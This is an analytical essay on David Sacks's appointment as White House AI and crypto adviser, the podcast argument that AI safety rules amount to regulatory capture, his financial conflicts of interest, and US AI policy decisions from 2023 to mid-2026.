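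Trump had made the same promise long before Sacks endorsed him, so Sacks did not win the pledge with his fundraiser. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump said he would cancel the order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans, both on his first day in office, according to The Washington Times (2024). *All-In* had attacked the order within days of its signing, and someone on Trump's staff may have been listening, but no reporting establishes that Sacks influenced the pledge. The pledge and the podcast overlap mostly on political bias. In the November 2023 episode, one of the hosts complained that the order called for models to account for diversity and equity. Neither Trump's promise in Iowa nor the platform's AI plank included the argument that the order would protect OpenAI.

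On 15 July Sacks spoke for six and a half minutes at the Republican convention in Milwaukee. The organisers sent him some ideas, and he "completely rewrote" them with an assistant, according to Justice (2024), in *David Sacks Shares What It Was Like To Trash ‘Forever Wars’*. The organisers accepted most of his version. He therefore largely chose what to say, and he attacked American involvement in foreign wars.

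Trump chose Vance as his running mate the same day, in mid-July. Vance had been making an argument about AI very close to the hosts'. Improve the News, which collects politicians' statements, quotes him that month as saying that AI regulations would "make it actually harder for new entrants" to innovate. Fortune (2024) reported that his views on AI reflected his ties to Silicon Valley figures who wanted to limit regulation. Sacks may well have been one of them, but Vance had worked for Peter Thiel and been a venture capitalist, so he could have heard the argument from many people.

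### What Trump announced

Before Trump named an AI czar, GZERO Media's *Trump wants a White House AI czar* reported that he planned to have one, and that Elon Musk would not get the job but would have a say in who did. Sacks had told his podcast audience that he probably could not work for the government full-time because his firm's agreements with its investors had a "key man" clause, which typically protects investors if a named partner stops running the fund. He said he might consider an advisory role.

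On the evening of 5 December 2024, Trump (2024) announced in *Statement by President-elect Donald J. Trump* that Sacks would guide policy on AI and cryptocurrency, "two areas critical to the future of American competitiveness", and make the country the clear leader in both. Sacks would also "safeguard Free Speech online, and steer us away from Big Tech bias and censorship", and work on a legal framework to give the crypto industry "the clarity it has been asking for". The rest of the statement was a short biography, which described *All-In* as "the top podcast in Tech".

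The statement doesn't mention AI catastrophe, regulatory capture, licensing, start-ups or Biden's order. "Competitiveness" refers to the United States against other countries, whereas the hosts' argument was about small American firms against large ones. The line about Big Tech is closer to Sacks's views, but it accuses the companies of censorship. In his argument about AI rules, he expected government officials to control what models produce. Crypto is the only subject on which the statement gives him a specific task.

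Trump's social media post announcing the appointment did not mention regulatory capture, but he does not usually use such phrases in celebratory posts, and a short post is a poor guide to why a president chose somebody. The omission would mean more if the other evidence pointed towards the argument. Sacks did not mention the argument either in his reply, quoted by MeriTalk, in which he looked forward to "advancing American competitiveness in these critical technologies".

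### A part-time adviser

Despite his title of White House AI and crypto czar, Sacks became a special government employee, a category for temporary staff who can work up to 130 days a year, with or without pay. He did not need Senate approval and did not have to disclose his assets publicly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2024). He could stay at Craft Ventures, but conflict-of-interest rules still applied to him. The White House later granted him waivers from those rules.

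Sacks was also to lead the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which makes recommendations. Neither position let him issue a regulation or overrule an agency. Axios' *Trump picks David Sacks as his AI guy* (2024) said he sounded more like an adviser: "Trump called Sacks a czar, but czars get to issue orders." Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI, Crypto Czar Faces ‘Tough Job’ to Promote Industries* (2024) likewise said he had no legal authority.

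Sacks had no formal powers as an adviser, so his influence would depend on how often the president listened to him, which nobody could know in December 2024. Ritchie Torres, a Democratic congressman who welcomed Sacks's "pro-tech tendencies", doubted that a crypto czar would matter much, because the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission make most of the decisions. No agency had comparable authority over AI, so a White House adviser probably had more room to shape policy on AI than on crypto.

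Sacks used up his allotted days as AI and crypto czar in March 2026 but stayed on as co-chair of the science council. He had not worked the days consecutively, according to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026).

### How people read the choice in December 2024

Altman posted his congratulations on X almost at once, and Musk replied with a laughing emoji. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's nightmare*, saw the appointment as bad news for OpenAI. Musk owned a rival and was suing OpenAI, and Sacks had said on the podcast a month earlier that it had gone "from nonprofit philanthropy to piranha for-profit company". The two men might steer government contracts to their own companies or push for a crackdown on a competitor.

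The day before the announcement, Altman told a conference in New York that using political power to hurt competitors would be "profoundly un-American" and that he didn't believe Musk would do it. In 2023 Sacks had accused Altman of trying to use the state against smaller rivals, and now journalists were asking whether Sacks and Musk would use it against Altman.

Goldman also thought OpenAI might gain, since Sacks wanted to speed up AI development and loosen restrictions, but she found his position hard to predict. He had reportedly deleted his uneasy posts about artificial general intelligence. In one, he wrote that the safety movement would probably attack OpenAI less if the company did not keep announcing that it meant to build such a system, and that "to the extent it might actually succeed, it's a reason for concern".

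Investors and founders reacted more to Sacks himself than to his policies. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, wrote, "I know he's an awful person from the things he's done," while the head of a software company could not think of a better choice. Axios' *Trump names Musk ally David Sacks "AI & crypto czar"* (2024) reports both remarks and notes that Sacks had spent part of the summer publicly fighting with other venture capitalists over his alleged treatment of a founder. Crypto companies were mostly delighted. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump’s Selection of an “AI Czar” Raises Concerns About Conflicts of Interest* (2024) objected that the choice gave private business interests another chance to benefit from government authority.

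At least one safety group, the Center for AI Policy (2024), welcomed him. The group, which lobbied Congress to require safe AI, put out a statement the same day calling Sacks "experienced and thoughtful" and "well-versed in both the challenges and the opportunities of AI". Lobbyists generally flatter an official they are about to ask for something, so the praise is weak evidence of what the group privately expected. But it had some reason for hope. Sacks had written about the dangers himself, and he was close to Musk, who had supported SB 1047. Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, had recently suggested that Musk might persuade Trump to adopt stronger safety standards. Six months later, Sacks was telling his listeners that groups like these were fronts for a few rich donors.

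### Why Trump might have chosen him

**Fundraising.** TIME wrote that Trump had "rewarded" Sacks with the post, and Bloomberg credited him with a key role in raising money from technology donors. The $12 million raised at the dinner was unusually large for that industry. By late May, people who worked in communications and electronics, a category that includes technology companies, had given only $1.4 million to Trump and his supporting groups that year, compared with $18.1 million to Biden's side. The figures are not strictly comparable, since some of the dinner's guests worked in finance. Sacks's fundraising explains why Trump would want to reward him better than it explains why the reward was AI policy, although Sacks had more or less ruled out the traditional reward of an ambassadorship. The day before the dinner, Bloomberg Businessweek reported his view that an ambassador's life seemed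 like "a lot of glad-handing".

Sacks had worked with Musk at PayPal and invested in Musk's companies. If GZERO was right that Musk had a say in the choice, these ties were a direct route to the job. Vance had called Sacks one of his "closest friends in the tech world", according to Blockworks' *Podcaster David Sacks cinches top crypto job in Trump Administration*, and had received most of the nearly $2 million that Sacks gave to national candidates in 2022 and 2023. Sacks got nothing visible in return at the time. In NPR's *How Silicon Valley's new tech right has profited by aligning with MAGA* (2026), Packer said that Sacks and Donald Trump Jr. played an important part in bringing Vance into Trump's inner circle. Rob Stutzman, a Republican consultant, had predicted in June 2024 that Sacks could gain influence "as Vance's star rises".

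The same circle had supplied officials to Trump's first administration, and the argument about AI doom played no part in their appointments. The administration made Ken Howery, who had worked at PayPal, ambassador to Sweden, and gave a White House technology post to Michael Kratsios, once chief of staff at Thiel's investment firm. Mark Woolway, another early PayPal employee who now works at Craft, served on the Treasury transition team in 2016, according to Fortune (2024).

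Half of the new title was about cryptocurrency, and much of the dinner's money came from people in that business. The law firm Mintz wrote in *Trump Taps David Sacks as AI and Crypto Czar* that Sacks is credited with changing Trump's mind about crypto, which Trump had once called a scam. That may give him too much credit, because Trump's campaign had started taking cryptocurrency donations in May, before the dinner. Trump also had more obvious candidates if he wanted only a crypto specialist, since Craft was better known for investing in business software.

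*All-In* had about 420,000 followers on Spotify in June 2024, and Trump mentioned it when he announced Sacks's appointment. The podcast also let Sacks question Trump before an audience of founders and investors. Goldman reported that Sacks said at the launch of the AI Action Plan in July 2025 that he had never expected to enter government until Trump came on the show. This is the closest thing to first-hand testimony about how the podcast led to his appointment. It dates Sacks's interest in government to June 2024, but this account does not explain what Trump saw in him.

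Sacks opposed Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump had promised to repeal. When Biden signed it, Sacks posted that America's one unparalleled asset was AI innovation driven by "a completely free and unregulated market for software development", and that this had "just ended". Mintz expected him to support "an open AI ecosystem where regulations do not stifle innovation". His views plainly suited the job, but so did those of many other Republicans in technology. Few of them had raised $12 million for Trump in an evening or were friends with Musk and Vance.

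### What the argument could have done

There is almost no evidence that the argument won Sacks the job. Stronger evidence would be Trump repeating the argument, an adviser recalling that it impressed him, or a rival candidate losing out because he disagreed with it. Trump promised to cancel Biden's order before Sacks supported him, and gave censorship as his reason. Personal ties and money would have been enough to put Sacks on any shortlist.

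The argument more plausibly made Sacks acceptable, since Trump could hardly have given AI policy to somebody who wanted to license models. But simply disliking Biden's AI order would have been enough to make him acceptable. Trump also wasn't very strict about the AI views of people around him in general. Musk had backed California's safety bill and still had a say in the appointment.

The argument had one advantage over an ordinary case for deregulation. Many of Trump's voters distrusted the big technology companies, and his first administration had brought antitrust cases against Google and Facebook. A rich investor who says that technology companies should be left alone sounds like their lobbyist, but he can oppose the same rules as an enemy of Big Tech if he says they were written to benefit OpenAI and Google. Sacks had been looking for a position like this since at least 2022, when he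 told an interviewer that the next successful Republican should represent working people against "oligarchs". This account of his motives is an inference from what would have been useful to him, and no one involved has described the choice in those terms.

The argument also shaped how people understood the job less than one might expect. Goldman, Mintz, and the longer reports by Axios and Bloomberg at the time of the announcement all described a deregulator, and none mentioned regulatory capture. Readers learned in December 2024 that Trump's adviser disliked rules and quarrelled with OpenAI. The charge that safety advocates were helping incumbents became central to his public image only after he took office.

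There is better evidence that fear of the government protecting large AI companies drew one of Sacks's allies, Marc Andreessen, to Trump. Andreessen has said that Biden officials told him and his partner in May 2024 that the government would limit AI to a few large, heavily regulated companies and leave no room for start-ups. The two men decided in the White House car park to support Trump. Former Biden officials told The Atlantic that Andreessen had it wrong, and that those present had at most predicted that the high cost of AI would favour large firms. One of them said Andreessen "needed a conversion story". Even if he misunderstood, he has given the hosts' argument as a reason for his choice, and a venture capitalist from his firm became Sacks's deputy. The argument may therefore have done more to bring investors into Trump's coalition than to get Sacks his post.

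The only account of Sacks's own reasons for choosing Trump is a guess by Jeff Giesea, an old acquaintance who wrote for the same conservative student newspaper at Stanford. Giesea imagined that Sacks saw pro-technology policies as a great improvement on an administration "mired in safetyism and identity politics". If Giesea is right, AI safety played a part in Sacks's decision, but that doesn't explain why Trump chose him. Sacks declined to be interviewed for Packer's article. The published accounts also leave out who first proposed him, whom else Trump considered, and what Musk and Vance said on his behalf. Any of these details would be better evidence than the wording of the announcement.

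## The financial interests of Sacks and his co-hosts

The hosts often judged a rule by who would profit from it, and the same test applies to them because all four invest in or run technology companies. As private citizens, they did not have to publish their holdings in 2023 and 2024, and much of what outsiders know about Sacks's investments comes from the paperwork for his later government job.

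### What the hosts owned in 2023 and 2024

In 2021 Sacks co-founded Glue, an AI-powered workplace chat tool, as Mintz noted when Trump appointed him. Glue opened to the public in May 2024, according to the entry *David Sacks* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The hosts interviewed Altman that month. A chat tool doesn't need its own frontier model. It can buy access from OpenAI or a competitor, or run an open-weight model, so it benefits when models are cheap and plentiful.

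The business-software companies that Craft backs are in much the same position. Craft has also invested in Replit, an AI coding start-up, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by a watchdog group. Even requiring a licence for only the largest models could have hurt firms like these by reducing the supply of free models.

Sacks also came to own a stake in xAI, Musk's rival to OpenAI, which stood to gain if OpenAI lost customers or political favour. He accused Altman of seeking regulatory capture in May 2023, two months before Musk announced xAI, so the stake is unlikely to have inspired the accusation. The same defence applies to the donors who feared AI before Anthropic existed. Sacks's stake could still have given him a reason to keep repeating the accusation.

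Palihapitiya's main AI interest was Groq, a chip designer that his firm Social Capital had backed early. Groq's chips only run models that have already been trained. Its customers mostly used them for open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, so restrictions on open weights would have hurt its business badly. Palihapitiya discussed the company on the podcast in February 2024. In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology and hire its leaders in a deal reportedly worth about $20 billion.

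| Investment | Lighter AI rules | More open-weight models | A weaker OpenAI or Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glue and Craft's software companies (Sacks) | Gain, if the rules cover AI products | Gain | Unclear, since the labs can be suppliers as well as competitors |
| xAI (Sacks) | Gain | Probably lose, because free models compete with it | Gain |
| Groq (Palihapitiya) | Gain, if the rules would restrict open models | Gain | Gain, if customers switch to open models |
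| Very young start-ups (Calacanis) | Gain | Gain | Unclear |
| Farming and life-science companies (Friedberg) | Small gain | Small gain | Little effect |

These interests mostly favour the position the hosts eventually shared, but they are a poor guide to what each man said at first. Palihapitiya had perhaps the most to lose from restrictions on open models, yet in April 2023 he wanted an agency like the FDA to regulate AI. Friedberg, who apparently had the least at stake, thought regulating AI was nearly impossible.

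### The waivers and the questions from Congress

A criminal statute forbids federal officials to work on matters that affect their own finances. The White House can waive the ban for a temporary adviser like Sacks. It did so for crypto, reasoning that his remaining interest was "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of his work.

The White House counsel, David Warrington, signed the crypto waiver on 5 March 2025. The Lever quotes it as covering "particular matters of general applicability", a legal phrase for decisions that affect a whole industry rather than one company. Sacks could therefore help write crypto rules, but the waiver did not clear him to work on a contract for a company he part-owned. A month earlier, Trump had fired the director of the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees conflict-of-interest rules.

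By then Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto investments, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks personally (Weiss, 2025). Before he took the job, the two had owned Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana, and Sacks had held shares in Coinbase and the online broker Robinhood. He kept interests in the private companies BitGo and Lightning Labs, which made up about 2.5 and 1.1 per cent of his assets respectively.

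Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, questioned these percentages in a letter to the ethics office (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). The White House had put Sacks's remaining stakes in private crypto companies at under 3.8 per cent of his investments, but the public did not know the total. If he had $1 billion invested, the stakes could be worth up to $38 million. That might matter little to a billionaire, as the White House assumed, but few voters would call it insubstantial. Warren also asked whether the ethics office had supported the waiver or only been consulted.

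On 13 June, the White House posted a second memo, this one on AI. Axios (2025) reported that Sacks was selling his holdings in companies that build the underlying models or run the largest data centres, and credited him with taking steps to reduce his conflicts of interest. He gave up his stakes in xAI, Meta and Amazon, but he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms tied to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025).

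The sales removed his most direct conflicts of interest. After selling his stake in xAI, he could no longer profit as a shareholder when it took business from OpenAI or Anthropic. Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic, so selling his Amazon shares also ended a small financial tie to a company he often attacked.

Craft kept investing in AI while Sacks was in office. In December, Fortune (2025) listed Craft among the backers of Resemble AI, which raised $13 million. Resemble sells security tools to businesses, including software that detects deepfakes. This investment may not gain from light regulation, because stricter rules on deepfakes could well bring Resemble customers.

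Members of Congress kept asking for details of Sacks's finances. Axios' *Elizabeth Warren asks Trump's crypto czar for public disclosures* (2025) reports that in March 2025 Warren asked Sacks to publish his disclosure report and prove that he had sold the cryptocurrencies that Trump planned to put in a national reserve. Two months later she told the ethics office that he had not replied.

In September, Senator Elizabeth Warren and seven other members of Congress asked whether Sacks had worked more than the 130 days a year that his temporary status allowed. Their letter says Craft could keep paying him only under that status (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). If he had worked every business day since the inauguration, he would have reached the limit on 25 July. Craft said he was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under it, and the White House said it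 counted only the days he worked as czar, but neither had published a total.

Warren and Senator Elissa Slotkin also asked two inspectors general to look into a deal to send AI chips to the United Arab Emirates. They said Sacks had been in a position to enrich himself through government decisions. According to Unchained, the White House replied that he had no financial interest in the deal.

### The New York Times investigation and the replies

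On 30 November 2025 The New York Times published "Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends". Five reporters examined Sacks's financial disclosures and hundreds of investments, most of them made through Craft, and concluded that he had "positioned himself to personally benefit" from his government role.

The reporters counted 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Gizmodo's *438 Reasons to Doubt That David Sacks Should Work* takes its number from the 438 companies that the filings classed as software or hardware firms, even though they marketed themselves as AI businesses or had AI in their names. Anyone who read only those labels would have badly underestimated Sacks's exposure to AI.

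Gizmodo thought Sacks unfit for the job but still pointed out a weakness in the count. Almost every technology start-up had begun to call itself an AI company in the previous two years. A stake in a firm that merely added an AI feature to an old product counts the same as a stake in Anduril, a defence contractor worth billions. The figure of 449 shows how widely his interests were spread, but not how much money he had at risk or how much any policy earned him. Working that out would require the value of each stake and the dates of his sales, and the Times found gaps in what his filings disclosed, according to the news article *NYT piece on SF tech mogul provokes wave of anger*.

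Gizmodo thought Anduril was the most telling example. The AI Action Plan, which Sacks helped write, urged the Pentagon to make more use of American AI companies. Two months later, Anduril announced a $159 million army contract to design prototypes for a night-vision and augmented-reality system. An Anduril spokesperson told the Times that the company was already talking to the army before the plan came out, and that its founder's skill at designing headsets made it an obvious choice. If so, Sacks probably wasn't responsible for the contract, though he still had a stake in a company that the plan would tend to help. The example also doesn't involve safety rules, the subject on which he accused others of self-interest.

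Sacks denied the article's conclusion. Before the article was finished, he hired a defamation law firm to write to the Times, and he later said its reporters had "willfully mischaracterized or ignored the facts". The Times said it remained confident in its reporting.

Sacks gave his main defence on *All-In*, which he had continued to co-host. He said the job had "actually cost me a lot of money" because he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of stakes in promising companies. This is plausible, at least for xAI, whose valuation rose steeply after he agreed to sell. He also could not postpone capital gains tax, as full-time officials who sell assets to avoid a conflict usually can, because the law excludes temporary officials. But he may have gained more on the assets he kept than he lost by selling the others, and it is impossible to tell without the missing values.

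Sacks also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among Craft's investments. Kathleen Clark, who teaches government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis and compared them to a presidential pardon in advance. An official needs a waiver only if he might otherwise break the conflict-of-interest law, so an approved waiver means that somebody judged that risk acceptable.

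His co-hosts defended him on broader grounds in a December 2025 episode, arguing that government needs people with industry experience. This argument has considerable merit. Someone who has financed start-ups knows how long one can survive without revenue, which a career official drafting a licensing rule might not. Such people nearly always have investments, and many will refuse a government job if they must sell them all. If Sacks had withdrawn from every decision that affected software companies, he would have had almost no work left.

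The argument supports hiring someone like Sacks more strongly than the secrecy. The White House could have used his experience and still published the value of his remaining stakes and the dates he sold the others. It could also have looked for an expert with fewer investments, such as a retired founder.

Dozens of technology leaders defended him on X. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, wrote that he had never seen Sacks "sharper or more necessary", and Fortune (2025) also named Altman among the leaders who reacted. Public Citizen's *David Sacks' Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve* called for his resignation. Praise from people whose companies his policies affected is weak evidence of whether he had a conflict, and Public Citizen relied on the Times's figures instead of adding its own.

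Steve Bannon, who opposed Sacks from the right, told NPR that he had a "bigger problem" with Sacks's judgment than with the conflicts. He thought Sacks cared about the industry's dominance and ignored public safety. Bannon also feared that Sacks and his allies would seek a federal bailout if AI investments collapsed. In 2023 Sacks had been one of the loudest supporters of a government rescue for Silicon Valley Bank, where many start-ups kept their money. In November 2025 he wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", but weeks later he warned that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession.

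### What a financial interest can prove

Sacks owned part of a competitor to OpenAI, and his firm made its money by investing in the kind of company he said AI rules would crush. If a financial interest is enough to discredit an argument, his case against the rules fails along with the labs' case for them. Otherwise, OpenAI's hope of profit does not refute its warnings. Whichever standard Sacks applies to Altman and Amodei also applies to him, and his critics must hold Anthropic and the donors who held its shares to the standard they use on him.

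A financial interest makes a person's word weaker evidence. Suppose someone with no stake would warn of a danger 80 per cent of the time if it were real and 20 per cent of the time if it were not. A listener who starts at even odds should move to 80 per cent after hearing the warning. Now suppose a company that profits from alarm would warn 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 60 per cent if it were not. The same listener should move only to 60 per cent. The company's warning is much weaker evidence, but it should still make the listener think the danger more likely than before. Sacks's predictions that rules will ruin start-ups are weaker evidence for the same reason.

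A speaker's financial interests matter most when the audience has to take a claim on trust. A lab that describes the dangers of a model nobody else has tested should have to show its results to outsiders, and Sacks's claim that lobbyists shaped Biden's order needed names or documents to support it. Those interests matter much less when anyone can check the reasoning, as with the arithmetic of fixed compliance costs, which is the same whatever Craft owns.

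People who argue against their own interest deserve more credit. That includes Palihapitiya, who supported a regulator early on, and the researchers who gave up shares to warn the public.

Investigators can also use financial interests to decide what to examine. A legislator should read a lab's proposed definitions and exemptions more carefully than its speeches, and should check whether an investor in open-model businesses ever accepts any restriction on open weights, even for very dangerous models.

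A more recent case suggests that shared money and staff are weaker evidence. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, found that two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action, a group that campaigns against AI regulation, are senior executives at Craft. Sacks endorsed the group when it launched. Craft replied that it is neither a donor to the group nor involved in it, and that employees may join nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. Sacks had called the groups that Moskovitz funded "almost different fronts" for one ideology. Anyone who accepts that description should at least suspect that Innovation Council is a front for Craft. If Craft's explanation is reasonable, a similar one should be allowed for the EA groups.

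Public office calls for a stricter standard than public argument. Listeners could weigh what Sacks said on a podcast in 2023 and ignore it, but they could not weigh advice he gave the president in private. Conflict-of-interest rules apply even to honest officials because outsiders can't tell which advice an investment has influenced. Sacks had seen something sinister in two Biden officials joining Anthropic after they left government, yet he kept his own position at Craft while serving in government.

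## How the argument was used in office and afterwards

From January 2025, Sacks advised the president on the kind of rules he had spent two years attacking on the podcast. Some of the government's decisions closely followed his reasoning, while others matched only his conclusion. By the summer of 2026, one of the government's decisions looked much like what he had warned about.

### The repeal of Biden's order

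Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another order to undo what agencies had done under Biden's. The text, reproduced in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, revokes policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation" and calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order also required Sacks and two other advisers to produce an action plan within 180 days.

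Neither passage concerns OpenAI shutting out start-ups. Any opponent of regulation could have written the first, and the second repeats the complaint about political bias that Trump made in Iowa in 2023.

Sacks himself justified the repeal that month by pointing to China. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that alarmed American investors, he wrote on X that Trump had been right to rescind the order, because it had hamstrung American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. "Hamstrung" is a strong word for a reporting duty that began at a threshold hardly any model had reached. Because the duty covered so few models, its repeal removed very little that a start-up would have noticed.

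### The AI Action Plan

The argument about incumbents appears in the action plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025 under the names of Sacks, the president's science adviser Michael Kratsios, and Marco Rubio. The plan quotes a speech that Vice-President Vance gave in Paris that February, in which he warned that restricting AI development "would not only unfairly benefit incumbents" but also paralyse a very promising technology. In the same speech, Vance urged his audience to be suspicious "when a massive incumbent comes to us asking us for safety regulations".

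Vice-President Vance was now making the argument the hosts had made about Altman in May 2023, and it also appeared in an official plan. This doesn't establish that Sacks was responsible, since Vance had already been making the argument himself in 2024.

The plan's section on open-weight models is closer to Gurley's talk. It recommends encouraging them partly because start-ups can use them without depending on a closed-model provider. Many start-ups also can't afford the long contracts that big cloud providers often require for large amounts of computing power, so the plan proposes a market where they could buy it more flexibly, as traders buy commodities. Those contracts were probably a bigger obstacle for a new AI developer in 2025 than any safety law then in force.

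But the plan also treats much of what Friedberg had called "fear porn" as a real concern. It says the most powerful models may soon create new national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assigns a federal testing centre to evaluate them. It recommends research into how models work because even their developers understand them poorly. It imposes no new duties on those developers, so Sacks could sign it without contradicting himself. Still, the government's position in July 2025 was that some of the dangers were real and that binding rules were the wrong response, which is different from saying that donors had invented the dangers.

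### The push to override state laws

With Biden's order gone, most of the AI rules left to fight were state rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The action plan then proposed withholding federal AI money from states with "burdensome" rules, and included a promise not to interfere with "prudent" ones. Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn to pass it through the annual defence bill, but failed.

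On 11 December Trump signed an executive order called *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The first reason it gives for opposing separate state laws is that 50 different regimes make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". The second is that some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models, with Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as the example. The order contains no claim that large AI companies had asked for these laws.

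Because a president can't cancel a state law by himself, the order set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the most onerous ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them. It also directed Sacks and Kratsios to draft a bill for Congress that would override state laws but leave certain subjects, such as child safety, to the states.

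The claim about start-ups is valid but incomplete. If understanding one state's law costs $100,000 in legal fees, 50 entirely different laws cost $5 million, which is half the revenue of a firm earning $10 million. But how much a start-up gains from preemption depends on which laws are overridden. Colorado's law covers AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, so it applies to many fairly small companies. Overriding California's SB 53 would save some work for Google and OpenAI but not for a typical start-up.

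OpenAI had asked for relief from state laws in its March submission, and trade groups for the other large companies also wanted national rules. This should have made the hosts suspicious by the test they had applied to Altman. A fairer reading is that large and small companies can both dislike laws that differ from state to state. If so, a large company's support for a policy is weak evidence that the policy hurts small ones, and the hosts had relied on that kind of evidence in 2023.

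### The dispute with Anthropic, October 2025

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published an essay titled "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). He called today's models "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and thought people could tame the creature only if they first admitted it was real. He advised companies to be open about what they are building and to listen to the public's concerns, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

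Sacks replied on X the next day that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He added that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as quoted in Pietsch (2025), *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sacks denied that the White House was targeting the company. In a later post he said he had only stated a policy disagreement, and pointed out that the government had recently approved Anthropic's Claude models for use by federal agencies. He also accused Anthropic of using Democratic states to bring in AI regulation and "woke AI" indirectly.

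Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a large donor to Democrats, defended Anthropic, which probably did it little good with Sacks. On 21 October Amodei published a reply of his own. He rejected the accusation and took care to agree with Vance about AI's benefits and dangers, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Amodei made three points that bear on the charge:

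- Anthropic sold its models to tens of thousands of start-ups, so damaging them would make no sense.
- SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.
- Anthropic preferred a single federal standard. It had opposed the ten-year ban on state laws because Congress had nothing to put in their place.

The exemption is his best point, because a company trying to crush small rivals would not ask legislators to spare them. His point about customers is weaker than it looks. The start-ups that buy Claude build on top of it, and Anthropic could profit from thousands of them while still wanting fewer newcomers to train rival models. The regulatory capture argument is about those newcomers.

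The claim in Sacks's post that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for state AI regulation also doesn't hold up well. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, on subjects such as deepfakes, chatbots for children, and hiring software. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, but that was one law, and in 2024 Colorado had already passed the law the administration complained about most. Sacks gave no evidence that Anthropic had pushed for a large share of the bills, which his claim would require.

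His claim about motive is even odder. In May he had told his podcast audience that Anthropic always believed its warnings. If he still thought so in October, "fear-mongering" was the wrong word for Clark's essay, which did not ask for a licence and reads much more like an anxious man describing his anxiety than a lobbyist's brief.

### Sacks leaves, and delays an order

Sacks announced in a Bloomberg Television interview on 26 March 2026 that his time as a special government employee was over. He said that as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology he could make recommendations on more than AI, according to Reuters. Mitchell reported that Sacks's fellow co-chair was Kratsios and that the members included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

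In April Anthropic had introduced a model called Mythos, whose ability to find and exploit software flaws worried officials in Washington. The White House responded by drafting an executive order. Most of it concerned the government's own computer security, but one section invited developers to show officials their most capable models up to 90 days before release. The White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May. Trump called it off about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their way.

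Sacks had telephoned Trump that morning, "unbeknownst to anybody", one official told reporters. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), he reportedly warned Trump that a voluntary review could become licensing in practice, slow American companies and give China the lead. Zuckerberg and Musk also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source as saying that Sacks "hated" the order and that it was "just something doomers wanted". The same source gave Trump's own dislike of regulation as the main reason for the cancellation, so Trump may have needed little persuading from Sacks.

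The draft already stated that nothing in the section authorized mandatory licensing. Sacks was therefore objecting to what the order might lead to, as he had with Biden's order in 2023. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, accept that this could happen. They also accept that a 90-day wait is a serious disadvantage in a fast-moving race, and that letting officials help choose who gets early access gives them "a lever to pick winners and losers". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, raised the practical objection that companies had recently released six models in three months, and a small federal office would have had trouble reviewing them all.

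They reply that killing the order would not keep the government out. Officials would still want to see dangerous models, and would get access through private deals with no settled rules. After a serious attack, officials would write harsher rules in a hurry.

On 2 June, Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and officials may help to choose those partners. The revised order kept the clause against licensing.

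A source told Axios that Sacks had secured the shorter window, the limit to advanced models and voluntary participation, which some people had wanted to make compulsory (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). The shorter window would cut the interest paid by the start-up in the earlier example, which borrowed $1 billion at 10 per cent, from about $25 million over 90 days to about $8 million over 30. Larger companies, too, had complained about the 90 days, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Anthropic welcomed the final version.

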